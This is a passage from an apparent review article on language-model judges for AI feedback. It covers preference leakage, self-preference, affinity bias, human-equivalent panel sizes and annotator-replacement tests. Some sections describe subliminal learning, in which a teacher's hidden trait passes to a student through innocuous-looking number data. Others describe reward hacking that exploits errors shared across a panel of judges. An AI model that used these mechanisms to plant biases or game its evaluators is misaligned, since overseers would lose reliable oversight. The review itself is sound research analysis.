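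For two judges A and B, let W_AB be the share of contests that the student trained on A's answers wins according to judge B. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-M_A}{M_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-M_B}{M_B}\right), \quad M_A=\frac{W_{AA}+W_{AB}}{2}, \quad M_B=\frac{W_{BB}+W_{BA}}{2}$$

The score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the average would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

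| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero means that the two judges gave the students almost the same win rates. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no bias towards their own students, or because they had much the same tastes to begin with.

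Using the Mistral students and the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li, Sun and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

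The judge's preferences remained almost intact after a second round of copying. In the second row, a model trained on the judge's answers wrote new answers, and a new student model was trained on those. The score fell when the judge was only related to the model that wrote the answers. But the judges in the last row were also older and weaker, which may explain part of the drop.

The leakage also grew with the share of the writer's answers in the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. This is good evidence that the training answers cause the bias. Part of the effect comes from surface features. When another model rewrote the students' replies to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost as large an effect.

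The leakage score was 5.2% for students trained on the larger models' choices between two replies, compared with 23.6% for students trained on those models' complete answers. Unlike a complete answer, a choice does not show the student how the larger model writes.

Preference leakage shows that a judge and a student can come to share preferences. *LLM See, LLM Do*, by Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), examined students as judges. They trained Llama 2 and Mixtral models on one another's answers to about 52,000 ordinary prompts and compared the models' verdicts before and after training. Agreement between models rose by as much as 13.2%.

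A student model can come to favor answers from its teacher's model family without becoming a better judge. When Mixtral learned from the smaller, weaker Llama 2, it chose answers from Llama-based models 4.4 percentage points more often, while its agreement with human raters fell from about 67% to 57%. Better judging could explain higher agreement when Llama 2 learned from Mixtral, because its agreement with human raters also rose, from about 52% to 56%. These models date from 2023, but the experiment is valuable because it links a change in a judge's verdicts to the model that wrote its training data.

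### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher model's trait from training data that seem unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A student trained only on those numbers could then become more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. If this happened easily between companies' models, removing biased text from the training data would not be enough to keep the bias out.

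The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called rank controls the size of the addition. They found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and that the transfer disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead.

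The effect also depended on the surrounding text. One student model mentioned wolves in about 98% of its test answers when its instructions named ChatGPT, as they had during training, but in under 1% when they named Qwen.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each rank. The trait then transferred most strongly at the lowest rank and steadily less at higher ones. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at the lowest possible rank named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student with all its weights retrained did so 3% of the time, although full retraining could also transfer the trait given far more data. The effect is therefore not just an artifact of LoRA, but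 it is weak under some common training conditions.

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. It therefore explains shared biases better among near-copies than among models that rival companies trained from scratch. Biases are more likely to spread between rivals' models through visible features such as style and content.

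Feng and colleagues also studied passing on a bias by filtering an existing set of human or model preferences. Their method keeps the comparisons whose preferred reply becomes relatively more likely when the teacher is given the biased instruction. Students trained on these comparisons can acquire the bias, even though the teacher wrote none of the replies. A developer who uses a model to filter preference data could therefore pass on some of that model's leanings.

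### Similar designs and converging representations

Most language models use the same basic design, the transformer, so they might find the same things hard to learn. Kim and colleagues found in a regression that models with the same architecture match more often when they err, but such models often also have related weights or training data. Goel and colleagues made a preliminary check with Mamba, which processes text differently from a transformer, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

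Models with different designs may also come to organise information in similar ways. A model represents each word or image as a list of numbers, and researchers can compare two models by checking whether items that are close together in one are also close together in the other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even between models of text and models of images. They proposed that the models are converging on a shared representation of the world that produced their data. The convergence was far from complete, since the best match between a language model and an image model scored about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1.

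Kim and colleagues cite other work showing that one model's representations can be translated into another's, and suggest that this common structure could explain the models' correlated errors. The link is plausible but indirect. Similar representations alone don't show that models share errors, since two models that both represent the world accurately will have similar representations and few errors to share. Convergence would produce correlated mistakes only where the models converge on something false, or where their common way of organising information leaves out a distinction needed to get an item right.

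### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

Models also give similar answers when there is no correct one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

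The main difficulty is knowing how much similarity to expect. As a guide to the scale, Jiang and colleagues give a figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the same models and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The averages Jiang and colleagues report for different models are therefore only slightly to moderately higher than one would expect from models with different ideas.

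Some homogeneity remains. When Jiang and colleagues compared answers from a single model, using a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with only 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas in the reanalysis. The river also appeared in 90% of the 43 models' metaphors for time, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses were much more alike than people's.

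This evidence is at most suggestive for panels of judges. Using similar metaphors is not an error, and models that write alike may still judge differently. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources and training on other models' outputs may explain the similarity, but say the causes remain unclear.

### Whether different data would help

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989 to programs developed by two different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities of failure under each method, the programs fail together at a rate of

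$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method also tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. A change in method can therefore remove the correlation only if it changes which inputs are hard. Using different text may not be enough, because two collections with no page in common could still repeat the same popular misconception.

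The preference leakage experiments are encouraging because reducing the share of one model's answers in the training data also reduced the bias. Bradley's finding that the wrong answers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct differed markedly from those of every other model he tested is also encouraging. Neither the base version of Llama-3-70B nor the instruction-trained 3.1 version stood out in this way. Models from the same family can therefore make quite different mistakes, and the contrast with the base version suggests that later training may be partly responsible.

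Neither result shows that different data would make a panel's errors independent. If Huh and colleagues are right that models converge because they learn about the same world, models trained on separate datasets would still share some of that similarity. A convincing test would have to change a model's data and show that its errors became less correlated with other models' while its accuracy stayed the same. According to Goel and colleagues, making a model less similar to others without harming its capabilities is an open problem.

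## How human raters compare

Correlated errors among models count against replacing people only if people's errors are less correlated. Kohli finds that, on the same three datasets, ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes and nine model judges are worth 2.2 to 2.5. But the ten labels don't represent ten actual people, which limits what the comparison can show.

### Ten labels from a pool of a hundred

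Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pooled distribution of the 100 human labels and treated them as the votes of ten interchangeable raters. He used the same standard of correctness and the same formula for effective votes as for the models. Inverting the formula gives the error correlation for each effective-vote figure.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of ten human labels | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
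| Error correlation, human labels | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Error correlation, nine model judges | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Most effective votes possible, human labels | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Most effective votes possible, model judges | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The human labels for any one item are drawn independently, so the labels are correlated only because people find some items harder than others. The same is true in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs, where failures are correlated only because some inputs are harder than others.

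This method can't detect the habits of individual raters, because each simulated rater is a mixture of many people. Suppose half of the people in a pool are strict about rude replies and half are lenient, so they split evenly on every borderline reply. Ten labels drawn at random from the pool will look like ten coin flips. But if a developer hires ten people who are all lenient, they will agree on every borderline reply. The pooled counts would be the same if each person decided at random. Kohli's figures are therefore a reasonable guide to raters chosen at random from a large and varied pool, but a poor one to a small team with similar backgrounds.

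Carelessness can also produce a low error correlation. A rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes mistakes that nobody else shares, which raises the effective number of votes. Model judges set to give their most probable answer make few such mistakes. Part of the difference between people and models may therefore come from random human error, which more labels can average out, rather than from a wider range of human insight.

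### When the majority is the standard

If the correct answer is defined as whatever most people choose, the majority can never be wrong, so a large enough sample of human labels will almost always give the correct answer. Model judges have no such guarantee, so the comparison favours people.

Suppose a rating guideline is badly worded for 10% of yes-or-no items, so that raters who follow it are right 10% of the time on those items and 90% of the time on the rest. Measured against the truth, their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the same as for Kohli's models on MNLI, and ten raters are worth 2.2 effective votes. If a researcher instead treats the majority label as the truth, the raters will appear to be right 90% of the time on every item, the measured correlation will be zero, and the ten raters will seem to be worth ten votes.

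If ten model judges gave the correct answer every time, this researcher would still mark all ten wrong on the badly worded 10%. The judges would appear to be 90% accurate with perfectly correlated errors, and therefore no more informative together than one judge alone.

Kohli acknowledges that the majority label may be only the most popular preference when people are divided. In the example, the problem can arise even when 90% of people agree. This doesn't mean the models' correlation is an illusion, because their errors also had a correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench, where each item has a fixed correct answer instead of a split of human votes. But Kohli gives no human figure for RewardBench, so the suggestion that only models lose independence remains unproven.

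### Raters who share guidelines or tools

Many of the things that cause models to err on the same items also affect human raters. A company may give all its raters the same instructions, train them with the same examples and hire them from the same few countries. This is often deliberate, because a developer wants everyone to apply the same standard. These measures make raters more accurate if the standard is right, but cause them to err together on any items for which it is wrong.

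AI tools could have a larger effect. Suppose each rater has the same accuracy, and with probability s submits one particular model's verdict instead of their own. Suppose also that the raters' own errors are independent of one another and of the model's. Two raters' errors are then correlated only when both use the model, so the correlation is s². If 40% of verdicts come from the model, the correlation is 0.16 and ten raters provide 4.1 effective votes. At 60%, the correlation is 0.36 and they provide 2.4, about as many as Kohli's nine models. The concern is realistic, because Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that language models wrote most of the answers they tried to collect from people.

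Researchers cannot measure how strong these effects are from human labels drawn independently from a pool. They would need raters who each label many of the same items, and correct answers from a source other than the raters' votes. They could then calculate φ for pairs of people as they do for pairs of models, and compare pairs who share an employer or a guideline with pairs who don't.

### What 32 model judges are worth in human labels

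Li and colleagues compare a panel of models with people by calculating the panel's human-equivalent size, the number of independent human labels per item that would match the panel on a stated measure. They do this without first choosing one correct label per item.

The analysis starts with each judge's deviation from the distribution of human labels. Suppose 60% of people gave an item the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third. A judge that picks the first label deviates from those shares by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, in that order. A judge that picks the second deviates by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, and one that picks the third by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. An ordinary error record would treat the second and third labels as equally wrong, but these deviations also show that fewer people chose the third.

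#### Matching the distributional error

Under the first rule, Li and colleagues average all the judges' deviations on an item, which gives the difference between the panel's split of votes and the human split. They square this difference for each label, add the squares, and average the sums over all items to get the panel's distributional error, E.

A small sample of human labels also differs from the full human distribution. If h_l is the share of people who chose label l, the expected squared error of one randomly drawn label is

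$$J = \text{mean over items of } \left(1-\sum_l h_l^2\right)$$

and the expected error of m independent labels is J/m. Setting this equal to the panel's error gives a human-equivalent size of J/E. On MNLI, J is 0.454 and the error of the 32 judges is 0.197, so the panel is worth 2.3 human labels.

#### Matching the diversity

The second rule concerns how varied the judges' deviations are. For each pair of judges, Li and colleagues calculate an alignment, which is 1 if their deviations always point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. They square these alignments and take the average, s̄. The diversity of a panel of k judges is then

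$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{s}}$$

They call this spectral diversity because it can also be calculated from the spectrum (the eigenvalues) of the table of alignments. To convert it into a number of human labels, they simulate panels of independent human labels and find the size at which a panel has the same spectral diversity.

| Human labels that match 32 model judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
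|---|---|---|---|---|
| By distributional error | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| By spectral diversity | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 |

The toxicity test used a partly different set of 32 judges.

#### Why the two sizes differ

One reason is that squaring shrinks moderate alignments. If every pair of 32 judges has an alignment of 0.3, the squared value is only 0.09 and the diversity formula gives 8.4. But the error left after averaging depends on the unsquared 0.3, so if each judge deviates as much as a single human label does, the panel is worth only 3.1 labels by distributional error. Squaring also removes the sign, so two judges whose deviations cancel count the same as two whose deviations reinforce each other.

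The diversity measure also ignores the size of the deviations, so judges can be far from the human distribution in different directions and still count as diverse. Li and colleagues construct a panel of four judges in which changing the votes raises diversity by 14% and distributional error by 25%.

The smaller number is the relevant one for a developer who wants the panel's votes to stand in for the split of human opinion. Diversity indicates how many different ways the judges depart from people, but not how closely their combined votes match the human distribution.

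Neither number measures the accuracy of the majority verdict. If the whole panel chose the first label in the 60–30–10 example, it would match the human majority, yet on that item it would be worth only 2.1 labels by distributional error. This is a fault in the panel if the people who gave the other 40% of labels read the sentence differently but reasonably, but not if they misread it. Li and colleagues warn that their sizes are "not general human-replacement rates".

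#### One judge compared with many

Their published totals can also be used to estimate the size of smaller panels. The rows below for one, five and nine judges are such estimates, for panels drawn at random from the 32 models.

| Model judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

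A single model judge is worth at least one human label. A panel of 32 is worth two to four human labels, and more judges of the same kind would add almost nothing. Correcting the panel's overall bias, such as choosing one label too often, would not help much either, because that bias accounts for 11% of the panel's error on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and 0.1% on AlphaNLI, and the rest varies from item to item.

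J is also the chance that two randomly chosen human labels for an item differ, which is 17% on AlphaNLI. With two possible labels, this chance equals 2q(1−q)(1−φ), where q is the error rate of a single human label and φ is the correlation between two labels' errors. Kohli's correlation of 0.16 gives an error rate of about 11%, so one human label matches the majority about 89% of the time. The average model judge in the panel of 32 did about as well, so this estimate also shows no clear advantage for people as individual raters on this task. Adding a second or third person still corrects more mistakes than adding more models, at least when the human majority sets the standard.

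This also reduces the savings from large panels. At the upper end of Lee and colleagues' estimate, a model label costs a tenth as much as a human one. At that price, 32 model labels cost as much as 3.2 human labels and are worth about the same, while five model labels cost as much as half a human label and are worth two or three human labels.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

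Researchers often justify using a model judge by reporting how often it matches the human majority. But individual annotators don't always match the majority either, so it is hard to know what rate of agreement is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the model with each human annotator.

The test requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and, for each item, counts how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside. The researcher then calculates the percentage of items on which the model gets at least as much agreement as the person, and the percentage on which the person gets at least as much as the model, with ties counting towards both.

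The model beats the person set aside if its percentage is significantly higher than that person's percentage minus an allowance for the extra cost of human labels. The allowance is 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. The researcher repeats the comparison with each person set aside in turn and corrects for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

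Because of the allowance, a model can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. For example, a model might do at least as well as an expert on 75% of items, while the expert does at least as well as the model on 85%. The model is 10 points behind, but with enough items the test can still count it as beating the expert.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. Results also varied within datasets. When rating skin lesions from photographs, the models passed on questions about colour but had trouble with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

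The exception was MT-Bench, where three experts chose the better of two conversations, the task closest to AI feedback. This seems to conflict with the finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. However, each expert in the newer test had labelled only about 82 items, and each item had an average of two raters. With so little data, the test did not establish that a model could replace these experts, but it also did not show that the models were worse.

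#### Annotators who label different items

The original test needs the same people to label all the items, which is rare when a developer hires many raters for a few judgments each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replace one of the three with the model's label. They measure agreement before and after the replacement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model passes if they can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.72, disagreement is 0.28, and agreement after the replacement must stay above about 0.69.

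The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though each model judged only the kinds of material it could process. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when each model's best prompt was used, but this gave models several chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

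Results varied widely by task. Every model passed when judging opinions in restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and replacing one human label with a model's reduced it to 0.61 at best. On the collection of sentence pairs and stories that Kohli and Li and colleagues used, human agreement was only 0.28, and it stayed the same or rose when labels from eight of the eleven models were substituted.

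Passing the test is less informative when human raters rarely agree. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Agreement on preferences between generated images, videos or voice clips was well below the recommended level. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences about text, agreement was 0.28, so the raters shared at least some judgment that a model could match.

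#### What passing leaves open

Both tests measure agreement with people, so they can't detect mistakes that the model and the people share. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing judges, even when the majority is wrong. A model can also pass because the human raters are poor, so Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to describe the annotators, report how well they agree with each other, and use a smaller allowance when agreement is low.

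A model can match the full pool of raters but not a particular group within it. Omar and colleagues examined DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety by annotators from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed the test when the researchers used labels from all annotators. When they ran it separately for each group, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators. This suggests that some human raters share judgments that the rest of the pool outvotes. The evidence for correlation between people is indirect, because the test does not measure φ and some groups may have had too few labels for a clear result.

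In both tests, the model replaces only one person, which is the tests' most important limit for panels. If a model passes, five copies of it would each pass too, because they give the same labels. Passing therefore doesn't justify replacing five people with five copies, or with five different models that make the same mistakes.

### Models that are more accurate than typical raters

Models can do better than people on tasks where the correct answer is known independently. Omar and colleagues used one such dataset, CIFAR-10H, in which annotators sort small photographs into ten categories. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Calderon and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT outperformed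 crowd workers at labelling text.

If a developer can afford only one label per item and the available raters are careless or lack the necessary knowledge, a good model is likely to give more accurate labels, and insisting on human ones can make the data worse. The tests by Calderon and by Omar are well suited to choosing between human and model labels.

Replacing human raters with a single model can change the pattern of errors across a dataset, even if the individual labels are just as accurate. When hundreds of people each label a few items, some prefer long replies and others prefer short ones, and a reward model trained on all their choices partly averages out these preferences. If a single model labels every item and prefers long replies, that preference affects the whole dataset, and the resulting errors push the reward model in the same direction.

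## Judges that share the errors of the model they train

Jury theorems deal with correlation between jurors, but not with mistakes the jurors share with the person on trial. Such shared mistakes become a practical concern with AI feedback, because the judges and the model they are judging are both language models. If both have learned the same false claim, the judges will approve answers that repeat it.

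### Marking with a faulty answer key

The simplest case is a judge that marks a model's answer right whenever it would have given the same answer itself. The accuracy it reports is then

$$\text{true accuracy} - P(\text{model right, judge wrong}) + P(\text{both give the same wrong answer})$$

The judge gives no credit for a right answer to a question the judge itself would have got wrong, and it gives credit for a wrong answer that it would also have given. The table shows this for a hypothetical judge that answers 80% of four-option questions correctly.

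| Model being judged | True accuracy | Error correlation with the judge | Same wrong answer when both err | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, independent errors | 60% | 0 | 33% | 51% |
| Weaker, from another developer | 60% | 0.4 | 60% | 65% |
| Weaker, from the same family | 60% | 0.5 | 80% | 72% |
| Stronger, from another developer | 90% | 0.4 | 60% | 81% |

The judge overstates the weaker model's accuracy only because the two models make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, the judge would understate that accuracy.

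Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data. On each of their two leaderboards, they took the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge and graded the other models against its answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

The second error could be more damaging in training. A model that has surpassed its judge would lose credit on exactly the questions where its answers were better, so training would push it back towards the judge's mistakes. Marking against a fixed key is an extreme case, because many model judges read the whole reply, and good reasoning might lead them to accept an answer they would not have given.

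### Affinity bias

An experiment by Goel and colleagues comes closer to how developers use judges. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine judges then decided whether each free-text answer was correct, without seeing the official answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to calculate the chance-adjusted similarity between each judge and each model.

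The nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble accurate judges. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly score and similarity are related after accounting for the models' accuracy.

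| Judge | Partial correlation between score and similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 |

All nine correlations are statistically significant. Squaring them shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The effect is weaker for the larger judges but doesn't disappear.

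Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after research on recruiters who favour candidates with skills like their own. The name may suggest a preference for similar models, which the experiment doesn't establish. A judge that has learned a wrong answer will accept it from any model, and models that make similar mistakes will give that answer most often, so the bias can arise without such a preference. Whatever the cause, a leaderboard can't remove the bias just by leaving the judge out of the ranking.

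Affinity bias can make even a fairly accurate judge rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge passes a share t of a model's right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. A model with accuracy a then has a score of f + a(t − f), the share of all its answers that the judge passes. If t and f are the same for every model and t is larger than f, the more accurate model always scores higher. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, models with accuracies of 60% and 50% score 62% and 55%. But if the judge shares many of the second model's mistakes and passes half of its wrong answers, that model scores 70% and ranks above the first.

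Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, examined when such scores are enough to recover the true ranking. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the ranking can be recovered if there are at least two judges and four models, and each judge beats chance and, except for its own outputs, treats all models alike. Affinity bias violates the last condition. With three or more possible marks, the ranking sometimes can't be recovered even under these conditions, however many judges and questions there are.

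### Self-preference and its disputed causes

A judge most closely resembles the model it trains when the two are the same model. This case matters because several developers have described methods in which a model judges its own outputs. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over others that are at least as good.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text. Koki Wataoka and colleagues suggested instead that judges favour text they find easy to predict, which would usually include their own.

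The August 2026 study *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* gives some evidence against the second explanation. Judges assessed selections made by models, so there was no writing style to recognise. Each judge's own selections should still have been the most predictable to it, but self-preference was not significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. Labelling the selections as the judge's own or another's did affect the results.

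Some models may favour their own answers because those answers are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. They looked at pairs with one right and one wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time.

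This figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a judge that always chose its own answer would also do well if that answer was usually right. When its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

Even this need not be a preference for the judge's own work. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own wrong answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6%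 of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

The remaining self-preference varied by model. On factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models', but this comparison used only 50 questions. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but under the new control the effect was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

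The 89.6% figure is a problem for a panel because most of the measured self-preference came from judges accepting wrong answers on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A developer can avoid the part that comes from a judge recognising its own text by choosing a judge unrelated to the model in training. But an unrelated judge is still prone to accepting wrong answers on any question that neither model can answer, and the studies of error correlation show that there are many such questions.

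Newer models still show some self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own programs by the rate for unrelated models' programs. This ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its high ratio comes from a small number of errors. Failures in its own programs may also have been harder to spot. But when they compared only programs that were similarly hard to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, though it was zero in the easiest.

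Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on a test of following instructions but did not eliminate it. They also studied medical conversations, where no program could check the answers, and used the five-family vote as the standard. By that standard, GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100. Comparing one judge with the panel's vote can reveal a bias particular to that judge, but not a mistake that the whole panel shares.

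### What selection does to a shared error

The measurements so far are of a fixed set of model outputs. Training a model on the judges' scores makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly only because the judges overrate them.

A simple form of selection is best-of-n, in which a developer samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that every judge on a panel overrates the same 2% of outputs, and that these score higher than anything else. With 100 samples, the developer will keep an overrated output unless none of the 100 falls in the 2%. The probability of keeping one is

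$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The number of judges doesn't appear in this formula because the judges all overrate the same outputs. If nine judges each overrated 2% of outputs independently, a majority would overrate about 4 outputs in 10 million.

| Samples per prompt | At least one overrated by all nine judges (shared 2%) | At least one overrated by a majority (independent 2%) |
|---|---|---|
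| 1 | 2% | 0.00004% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.0004% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.04% |

This panel would be right 98% of the time in a test on ordinary outputs, but wrong about most of the outputs it selected from 100 samples.

Partial overlap in the judges' errors is enough to cause problems. Suppose the correlation between any two judges' overrating errors is only 0.1, lower than the average error correlation in any of the mixed panels described earlier. If the overlap is common to all nine judges, they all overrate the same 0.2% or so of outputs. The highest-rated of 100 samples would then be one of these outputs about 18% of the time.

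Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse judges that give numerical scores. They treat each score as the output's true quality plus an error. Part of the error can be common to all the judges and part specific to one. Averaging the scores of k judges leaves an error with variance

$$v = \text{Var}(\text{shared error}) + \frac{\text{Var}(\text{individual error})}{k}$$

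If the errors are normally distributed and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, the average score overstates that output's quality by at most √(2v ln N) in expectation. This bound excludes any error that is the same for every output, since it can't change which output is chosen.

For example, suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.25 and each judge's individual error has a variance of 1. With 100 outputs to choose from, the upper limit on the overstatement is 3.4 points for one judge, 1.8 for nine and 1.5 for an unlimited panel, though the actual overstatement may be smaller. Raising the number of outputs to 10,000 multiplies each limit by about 1.4, so the limit for an unlimited panel rises to 2.1. Adding judges can therefore offset a wider search only until the shared error dominates.

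An error that all the judges share doesn't show up as disagreement between them. If nine judges all score an output at 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge overrating it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions, so someone has to supply information about quality from outside the panel.

Reinforcement learning goes further than best-of-n because it changes the model that produces the samples. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that the errors a trained model picks up from its judge are wrongful rejections of answers that share a recognisable feature. The judge may be only somewhat more likely to reject such answers, but the trained model can learn to avoid them entirely. A jury whose members share this tendency passes it on, so shared errors can suppress good outputs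 as well as promote bad ones.

### Experiments with several reward models

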